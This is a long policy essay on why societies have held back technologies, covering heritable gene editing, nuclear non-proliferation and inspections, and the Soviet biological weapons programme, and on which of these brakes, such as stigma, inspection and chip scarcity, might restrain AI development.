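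Maas, too, thinks that people overlook the technologies nobody built. When we do notice an unbuilt weapon, we tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would predict from self-interest and often better than people expected at the time.

Some of Maas's cases are weak. He says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers came to see petrol as more masculine. But the batteries of the time were heavy and stored little energy, so electric cars couldn't go far, and buyers who wanted to tour would have had a reason to prefer petrol whatever they thought about masculinity. Maas also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and a 250-year firearms ban in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who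 faced no serious foreign enemy for most of that time and kept guns of their own.

One of his examples is about AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. The programme had disappointed its funders, and fear of intelligent machines had little to do with the decision. Funding returned when the methods improved.

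Maas accepts that some builders stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that political infighting stopped others. He finds only "a few" cases where people seem to have stopped because of risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. A few cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they are far fewer than 160. A public renunciation can also be false, as when the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to end it.

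### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing comes closer than any of these to being a technology that most of the world has agreed to forbid. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell so that the child will pass the change on to its own children. In the 2010s, CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made this feasible in ordinary fertility laboratories. Doctors already use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells, but the patient's children do not inherit those changes.

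Scientists objected to editing embryos for pregnancy before anyone had done it. CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, destroy a whole chromosome, or edit only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it might approve an embryo whose other cells carry serious errors. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the international scientific summits and national academies have continued to say it is too early to try.

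Many governments wrote this view into law. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), a survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that 75 of 106 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. No country explicitly permitted it, according to Dalhousie University (2020). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by the same researchers, also cites the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty that forbids heritable editing and that 29 European countries have signed. The United States, China and Britain are not parties to it. American law relies on a clause of about 100 words that Congress adds to its spending bills every year. The clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that uses edited embryos, and the prohibition would lapse if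 Congress left it out one year.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had broken the norm. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable a gene that the virus needs to enter cells. Twin girls were born that autumn, and a third child followed in 2019. The children gained little, because clinics could already keep a father's HIV from reaching an embryo by washing the sperm. Several American scientists had heard about his plans beforehand, but none went public.

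Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) summarises research that found that the new Chinese rules were effective but had gaps, partly because regulators feared stifling innovation. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has left prison and continues gene-editing research without government support.

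Nearly eight years after the announcement, he was still the only researcher known to have implanted edited embryos, according to McCarthy (2026), *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*. The same article describes how weak the oversight of less notorious work can be. A girl died in a Shanghai trial of a gene-editing treatment that would not have affected her descendants. Her parents had paid $860,000 towards developing it. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment had contributed to her death, but the doctors didn't disclose the death and the penalties were minor. Well-established scientists at a leading university ran the trial, so prestige and formal rules did not guarantee good conduct.

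Somebody could also edit an embryo in secret. He Jiankui attracted attention by announcing what he had done, and might not have if he had kept quiet.

#### Looking for a way round

Companies that want to sell embryo editing have explored both moving to countries that allow it and trying to change the law at home.

*Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported in November 2025 that a San Francisco startup called Preventive was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo. Preventive's backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company had been searching for places that allow the work, and its executives had privately said they had found an interested couple. Long told KQED, a San Francisco radio station, that the company was considering the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denies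 this account and says it does only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

Another Californian startup, Bootstrap Bio, looked to Honduras as a place to run trials. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that these might begin in 2026 or 2027, but the company closed in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, also closed. A WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict.

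Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. It tests gene editors on donated embryos without starting pregnancies, and Tie hopes its data will persuade Congress to drop the ban. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) quotes the law professor R. Alta Charo, who fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules. Something similar has already happened with three-person IVF, a fertility technique that the United States prohibits. The medical news site STAT found in November 2026 that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely.

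Other governments are tightening their rules. Japan already prohibited using edited embryos in pregnancies, but without penalties, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*. In July 2026 its parliament passed a law with prison sentences of up to ten years. Basic research may continue if scientists submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited Designer Babies*.

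#### How strong was the temptation?

The norm has probably made embryo editing much harder to sell. A company has to find investors and doctors willing to join a project that most scientists condemn. It also needs editing tools, and the Broad Institute, which licenses the most precise versions of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences forbid heritable use in humans. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks the American spending clause has "held a line" and bought time for debate.

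But few people have had much reason to edit embryos. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually make several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. Editing offers an advantage only to the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, because of sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay a startup much for editing.

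A larger market would come from parents who want taller or cleverer children. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that producing such children was the only point of editing embryos. Experts doubt that editing would work for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes. If it did work, the temptation to break the ban would be much greater.

Better tools are also weakening the safety argument against editing human embryos. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that two new studies edited human embryos with unprecedented precision using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the research, said that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos "was a non-starter"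 but now saw it as possible in future. Scientists who object only because a procedure is unsafe would have no objection once it became safe, but Hurlbut's objection, that society should decide whether to alter the human species, would still apply.

### Which of these brakes would work on AI?

Unclear profit helped hold back all four technologies, but it hardly applies to AI. AI Impacts expected AI companies to capture the value of their work more easily than the builders of nuclear plants or geoengineering schemes could, and pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023. Maas notes that projects have been easier to abandon when the path was long and uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way, especially when a single institution controlled them. DARPA, for example, could cancel its own work on thinking machines. AI companies sell a product at every stage, and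 no single company or government could cancel all their work.

Extra cost slows AI less than it slows reactors. Engineers learned to build reactors cheaply by building many of them, so rules that cut orders also slowed the technology's improvement. An AI company can train and test a model, and use it to help design the next one, without ever releasing it. A ban on release would still hurt the company, since customers and investors pay for the next training run. But to stop a dangerous model, a regulator would also have to control training and internal use.

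Fear has had powerful effects, but mostly within individual countries. Fukushima turned Germany against nuclear power, while France kept its reactors. Public fear is also hard to direct. Chernobyl was a good reason to build safer reactors, but many people concluded that there should be no reactors at all. The AI break-ins of July 2026 frightened 22 leaders into signing an appeal, but the US president rejected international control within a day. An accident that killed people might have a greater effect, though possibly only in the country where it happened.

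The professional stigma that stopped geoengineering experiments and embryo editing came from scientists who mostly had no financial stake in the work. Climate scientists depended on universities, journals and public grants, so their colleagues' disapproval could end a project. AI researchers work largely for companies that want better models, and they gain reputation by building the best ones. More than a thousand of them have asked for the tools to slow down together, but that is much weaker than condemning a colleague who trains the next frontier model, as scientists condemned He Jiankui for editing embryos.

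Stigma also depends on people being able to see the offence. An unlicensed nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Governments also have to agree on what counts as an offence. Implanting an edited embryo is easy to define as one, but experts still dispute which AI models are dangerous.

The easiest restraint to copy is the uneven blame that makes regulators cautious. Ethics boards and nuclear regulators don't share the profits of what they approve, so they are blamed heavily for an accident and gain almost nothing from a success. Under the White House accord, by contrast, AI companies choose their own auditors. An independent licensing body for AI would probably lean towards refusal, as ethics boards do. It would also make the same kind of mistake, and could delay a useful medical model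 because of a small risk.

### How much do a few defectors matter?

In 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets ignored the norm against geoengineering and released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico. Each balloon carried a few grams, far too little to affect the climate, and the Mexican government announced a ban a few months later. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment was a serious wrong that put three children at risk, but any genetic errors could spread only as fast as those children have descendants.

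In cases like these, harm is roughly proportional to the number of people who break the norm, so a norm that stops 95% of would-be violators prevents about 95% of the harm.

AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. If so, success on the scale of nuclear power regulation would not be enough. If 20 developers could build such a system, and strong norms cut each one's chance of going ahead to 5%, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, as long as they decide independently. In practice their decisions would be linked, since a developer that saw a rival go ahead would have more reason to follow. If the average chance stayed at 5%, this link would make it more likely that no developer goes ahead, but also more likely that several do if any does.

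People disagree about whether one system could do that much damage. But a weaker version of the problem arises even if no AI escapes human control. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the other 19 can't protect anyone from that model by holding back.

The number of capable developers matters as much as their restraint. If only five could build the system, and each still had a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would fall to about 23%. He Jiankui needed only a few colleagues and a fertility clinic to create gene-edited babies, whereas training a frontier model today takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. A shortage of chips could therefore limit dangerous AI development much as stigma limits embryo editing, as long as training a dangerous model takes that many chips.

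## Did nuclear inspections and treaties reduce the wish for the bomb?

Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The scarcity of these materials has limited nuclear weapons, and for more than fifty years an international agency has sent inspectors to account for them. This makes nuclear weapons the closest precedent for a global body that polices AI. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than governments once expected, but the inspectors deserve only part of the credit. Most governments that gave up on the bomb did so for their own reasons, and those that still wanted it usually stopped because an ally or an enemy made them.

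### The bargain and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire a bomb, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some confidence that their neighbours were not seeking one either. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. More than 190 countries have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea left.

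The United States and the Soviet Union created the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) together after China's first nuclear test surprised them both in 1964, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 1946 they had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The NPT demanded much less of them, since neither had to give up any warheads.

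The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that the other members keep their promise. It can do this because making the material for a bomb takes large and unusual equipment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, to 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for a bomb. The other route is plutonium, which forms inside reactors and has to be separated from the spent fuel in a chemical plant.

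Each government declares its nuclear sites and materials. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the operators' records, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect if about 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium goes missing, the amount the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

Inspectors find it much harder to discover what a government has left out of its declaration. Until 1991 the agency mostly checked that declarations were correct and did little to check that they were complete. After it missed a large secret programme in Iraq, it wrote the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By CSIS's count, 133 countries have concluded one. Even so, the agency largely missed a site in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors can't force their way into a building or penalise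 anyone. When a government refuses them, they tell the agency's board of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

### Fewer bombs than anyone expected

In 1957 American intelligence listed ten leading candidates for nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and predicted that Sweden would have its first by about 1961, as Potter recounts in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (2010). In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. The number has risen from four at the time to nine today.

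The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later took its bombs apart. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them up.

Many of the countries that stopped could have carried on. Sweden and Japan, for example, had the engineers. In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb in a crash programme.

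Jacques Hymans, one of the scholars Potter discusses, argues that if the NPT had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, they should have spread much faster before the treaty existed. Yet only five countries had tested one by 1970, when the treaty took effect. Etel Solingen studied nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that stayed non-nuclear had decided to do so before they ratified the treaty. But building a bomb was much harder in 1950 than in 1990, so the slow early spread doesn't prove that the treaty was unnecessary.

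### What governments want a bomb for

The usual explanation for why countries build nuclear weapons is security. A country builds a bomb because a rival has one, and its bomb then frightens another country. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) discusses this explanation along with two others, domestic politics and norms.

If governments want the bomb for security, the NPT helps them coordinate. Each would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but will go without the bomb if its neighbours do too and it would get enough warning if one of them cheated. Early warning has the same effect in the two-player game.

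Sagan complained that historians often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. India is his main counterexample. China fought a war with India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, but India did not test one until 1974. In between, its prime ministers and the heads of its atomic energy commission disagreed about whether India should have one. The defence minister learned of Indira Gandhi's final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody asked the armed forces how they would use the weapon. Gandhi was unpopular at the time, amid a recession and riots, and her support rose by a third in the month after the explosion. She was also crushing a railway strike that month, so the bomb may not explain all of the rise.

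Scientists play a large part in Sagan's domestic explanation. Weapons often begin in state laboratories, where researchers like them because they are "technically exciting" and bring in money and prestige. These researchers then find sponsors in the armed forces and in politics, and a foreign threat gives them an opportunity to win support. Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet work fits this account, though Sagan's scientists also have to persuade others to fund the work.

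The norms explanation is that governments want what they think a modern state should have. Sagan compares some weapons to national airlines, which small countries run at a loss. A treaty can change what counts as respectable. Potter describes research by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt on countries that became independent after 1961, when the UN passed an Irish resolution against the spread of the bomb. They found that these countries tended to see being non-nuclear as the mark of a good citizen, while older states found it harder to stop seeing the bomb as something a modern state should have.

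In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, Farago (2025) disputes Sagan's ranking of the motives, arguing that fears about security shape both domestic politics and norms. The dispute is hard to settle because ambitious scientists and frightened generals often both want the bomb, but the motives call for different remedies. An American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons reduces the ally's fear but also suggests that nuclear weapons are worth having. Inspectors can ease fear of a neighbour somewhat, and can help officials and power companies at home who don't want to lose their foreign fuel. They have little to offer a prime minister who needs a quick popular success.

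### Does the treaty restrain anyone, or do the willing join?

Members of the NPT seek nuclear weapons less often than other countries do, but that alone is very weak evidence that the treaty reduces the wish for them, because countries that don't want the bomb may be more willing to join. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want the bomb, and that the treaty affects nobody's plans. The other 80 all join because they give up nothing they want, and 5 of the 20 join as well, perhaps to get reactors. Then 5 of the 85 members (6%) want the bomb, compared with all 15 of the countries outside, so the treaty looks extremely effective even though it had no effect.

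Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. They looked at countries year by year in the decades after the treaty took effect, and used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified. Then they matched pairs of very similar cases in which one country had joined and the other hadn't. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they found that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. The treaty also seemed to reduce the chance that a country acquired them.

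Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between the matched countries would have to be quite big to reverse the nearly sixfold gap. But we should expect hidden differences here, because the matching can use only what governments reveal, and a government that wants a bomb tries to look like one that doesn't.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to seek weapons, and that the treaty offset this effect by spreading nuclear technology. Bleek found that signing had no effect on whether a country started a weapons programme, but that members who started one were less likely to finish. If he is right, the treaty makes the later steps towards a bomb harder but does not reduce the wish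 for one.

All of these studies rest on poor data. Governments keep their weapons programmes secret, so historians disagree about when many programmes began and ended. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying two or three can change a study's result.

A CSIS analyst thinks the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", which in econometrics means one that no available data could answer. An ideal experiment would rerun history without the NPT or assign countries to it at random. The statistics don't distinguish between members that joined or stayed for different reasons. Some never wanted a bomb, some wanted one but joined reluctantly under pressure, and others joined under one government and regretted it under the next, but found that leaving would attract too much attention.

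The analyst still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible, and thinks the treaty has probably made the bomb harder to build and cheats easier to stop. That reading seems fair, though it rests as much on particular countries' histories as on the regressions.

### Governments that stopped wanting it

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, the only country to have done so with weapons it made itself. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his predecessors had wanted a deterrent against Soviet expansion, particularly once Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. By 1989 Angola had a ceasefire, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending, so South Africa no longer faced the threat the bombs were meant to deter.

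Sagan doubts parts of this story. South African scientists began their research in 1971 and tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974. The prime minister approved building explosive devices later that year. All of this happened before the Cubans landed. The scientists say they wanted explosives for mining. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which is odd if it was meant as a deterrent. De Klerk asked for a plan to dismantle the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His officials burned the programme's records before revealing that it had existed. Sagan thinks they feared that the African National Congress would inherit the bomb.

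On either account, the motive went away for reasons other than inspections. The government dismantled the weapons before it let the IAEA in. Inspectors then spent about two years checking old production records to make sure no uranium was missing. The inspections made the decision to disarm believable to everyone else, but did not cause it.

The NPT played a secondary part in the three former Soviet republics as well, according to Potter's own research. Ukraine's leaders worried most about economic collapse and separatism in Crimea, and warheads would help with neither. Kazakhstan's leaders accepted the American argument that their civilian nuclear industry depended on giving the weapons up. Stanislav Shushkevich, who led Belarus, was a nuclear physicist who considered the bomb immoral. A renewed threat can revive the wish for a bomb, and since Russia has invaded Ukraine, a government in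 Kyiv might well weigh the choice differently today.

Argentina and Brazil are a more encouraging case for inspection. Both ran nuclear programmes in the 1970s that could have led to weapons, and Argentina's defeat in 1982 by Britain, a nuclear power, gave it more reason to want the bomb. But both countries replaced their military rulers with civilian governments that wanted trade and foreign loans and had little enthusiasm for expensive navy projects. In 1990 they renounced the bomb together, and the next year they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. Domestic politics had weakened the wish for the bomb, and mutual inspection let each government check that the other was keeping its promise.

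### Governments that others stopped

South Korea and Taiwan had the skill to build a bomb and good reasons to want one. President Park Chung-hee started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division from South Korea, and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. Washington threatened to end its help with nuclear power and hinted that the alliance was at risk. Park cancelled the French plant in early 1976. Taiwan began its programme after China's nuclear test in 1964. American pressure stopped it in the 1970s, and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA left the country.

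Both governments gave up the means to build a bomb but kept much of their motive. They were able to give up the means because American forces still protected them, even though the United States had also threatened them. Potter notes that Solingen doubts how much such guarantees matter. Japanese interest in a bomb, for example, has not risen and fallen with Japan's confidence in its ally. But South Korean interest revives whenever people doubt American protection, and in recent polls around 70% of South Koreans have said they want nuclear weapons.

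Bombing can also block a nuclear programme. In the standard example, from 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad, before it started running. CSIS lists the raid among successful cases of enforcement. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources in her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without much organisation or political commitment before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein ordered a determined and secret programme to enrich uranium afterwards.

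After their work was blocked, Iraqi engineers continued in secret with different methods. They gave up on making plutonium in a reactor that anyone could photograph and turned to other methods, including an electromagnetic process that the Manhattan Project had used and American officials had long since declassified. Iraq remained in the NPT throughout. Inspectors came to its main nuclear centre twice a year to count its declared fuel, while scientists worked on the bomb in buildings the inspectors didn't visit.

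After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the victors found a complete weapon design. Iraq also held about 36 kg of highly enriched uranium, much of it reactor fuel that the inspectors knew about. Experts later concluded that a test may have been less than a year away. Inspectors were far more effective in the following years, when a defeated Iraq had to let them dismantle its facilities. By 2003 they correctly found that Iraq had no active programme.

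### North Korea and the black market

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Their samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It threatened to leave the treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

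CSIS points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. This is roughly right, although American intelligence thought in the 1990s that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea had to leave the treaty to finish building a weapon. The inspectors gave the world a decade's notice, but nobody found a way to make North Korea feel safe, or to stop it by force without consequences they were unwilling to accept.

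Other governments tried to avoid the inspectors by buying in secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using middlemen in Dubai and elsewhere and, later, a factory in Malaysia. Intelligence agencies, not the IAEA, uncovered the network. In October 2003 American and British officials arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted. Two months later, Libya gave up its programme and invited inspectors to verify this.

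Khan showed how easily nuclear know-how spreads. His drawings reached three continents, and his network also gave Libya a warhead design. But after years of buying equipment, Libya had produced no weapons material. Its engineers had the designs but could not get thousands of centrifuges to work together.

### Iran since the bombing

Iran signed the NPT under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic remained bound by it. Its secret enrichment work came to light in 2002, and the IAEA documented it from 2003. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted a deal that capped enrichment at 3.67%. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further.

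The inspectors knew the size of this stockpile until 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked. The United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes also ended the inspectors' access. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors were due to see it the next day. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

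Inspectors returned to undamaged sites later in 2025, as TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* describes. Their access shrank again after a second American and Israeli war against Iran began in February 2026. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, they saw only the Bushehr power station. In its report that month, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This gap in knowledge is not evidence of a bomb. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, has seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But a government hiding material would be unlikely to return it to sites under such close watch.

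The usual procedure has produced no result. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto Council action, voted against, so action is unlikely, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The committee that should oversee UN sanctions was also paralysed, Kossaify reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

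Iranian officials cite attacks on the country as a reason to resist inspections and leave the NPT. The head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the UN nuclear agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, and that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Lawmakers have drafted a bill to leave the treaty. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, said the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes, but added that Iran still did not intend to build a bomb (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). On 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said members would pass the bill quickly if the country's leaders decided to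 leave, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

These officials have an interest in blaming the attackers, and Iran was concealing nuclear work long before anyone bombed it. But other governments will understand their argument. Iran let inspectors into its plants and two nuclear powers bombed those plants, while North Korea expelled its inspectors, built the bomb and has not been attacked. The strikes set back Iran's ability to build a bomb, though nobody outside Iran can measure by how much, and they probably strengthened its wish for one.

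The treaty is in poor condition more generally, though only North Korea has ever left it. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a joint text for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The next conference is in 2031. *Durable institution under fire?* (2021) credits much of the treaty's success to the periods when two superpowers, and then one, dominated the world, and warns that the treaty may do less well in a world of several rival powers.

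### What would carry over to AI?

The nuclear lesson most applicable to AI is that inspections work best between rivals who would each rather stop. Argentina and Brazil had already lost most of their enthusiasm for the bomb, and inspecting each other made it safe to stop pursuing it. Several heads of AI companies say they are in a similar position. The approach doesn't depend on uranium, but inspectors do need something they can reliably check.

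American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan could also have a counterpart in AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous models, they could press their allies and customers to do the same, much as the superpowers did with the NPT. But the NPT let the strongest countries, the first five to build bombs, keep them, and tried to stop others from building their own. With AI, the first builders are the main worry, and neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could restrain it.

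The raids on Osirak and Iran are a warning against enforcing an AI agreement by destroying data centres. A government that loses one to a missile may build the next in a tunnel and turn inspectors away. Recovering from a strike would be harder with chips than with uranium, because a country that cannot make its own advanced chips needs a foreign supplier to replace them. Iran already had its uranium and could move all of it in a few lorries.

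Other parts of the nuclear record depend on features of uranium and plutonium that AI lacks. The amount of uranium in a bomb has hardly changed since 1945, while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel enriched to 4% from weapons material enriched to 90%, and a country can run power stations for decades without enriching uranium to anywhere near 90%. But the same chips can train useful and dangerous models, and some models are both.

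Uranium also can't be copied. If Iran's missing 440 kg went to another country, Iran would no longer have it, and the buyer would have only enough for about ten bombs. Khan could sell the instructions but not the finished material, which is why Libya got so little for its money. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the equivalent of both the instructions and the material, so the nuclear precedent is most useful before that happens.

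The bomb was easier to forgo than AI would be, because the bomb makes no money. Hymans suspects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks successful because few leaders ever wanted nuclear weapons. A global AI regulator would have to restrain many more developers who still wanted to continue.

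## What did inspectors add to the bans on biological and chemical weapons?

Inspectors looking for biological or chemical weapons have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a pesticide plant can make ingredients for nerve gas. Arms control experts use the term dual-use for equipment and research that have both peaceful and military uses. The chips that train AI models are also dual-use.

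Comparing two treaties gives a rough idea of what inspectors add. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, in effect since 1997, has an agency that inspects about 200 industrial sites a year. Moscow joined both treaties and appears to have broken both. Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the chemical weapons agency until 2018, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, still think such precedents should guide AI policy. They argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) that the world has governed global risks before and must now do the same for AI.

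### A ban that nobody checked

In July 1969 Britain proposed a draft treaty that would have banned germ weapons everywhere, banned research on them, and provided for inspections. President Nixon ended America's own programme that November, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military use, and supported the British proposal. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, and that the text it then negotiated with the United States dropped both the research ban and the inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, and the United States had little reason to insist on them, since it had already given up its own germ weapons and could answer a germ attack with nuclear ones.

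Under the Biological Weapons Convention, members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat

In late 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet germ weapons programme. The programme had existed since 1928 and had relied on germs found in nature. Its scientists now set out to improve them with genetic engineering, for example by making plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

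Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that secretly answered to the defence ministry. The Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so another plant full of fermenters looked normal. Leitenberg counts 40–50 research and production facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its bombers could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so Leitenberg thinks the targets would have been in Europe and China.

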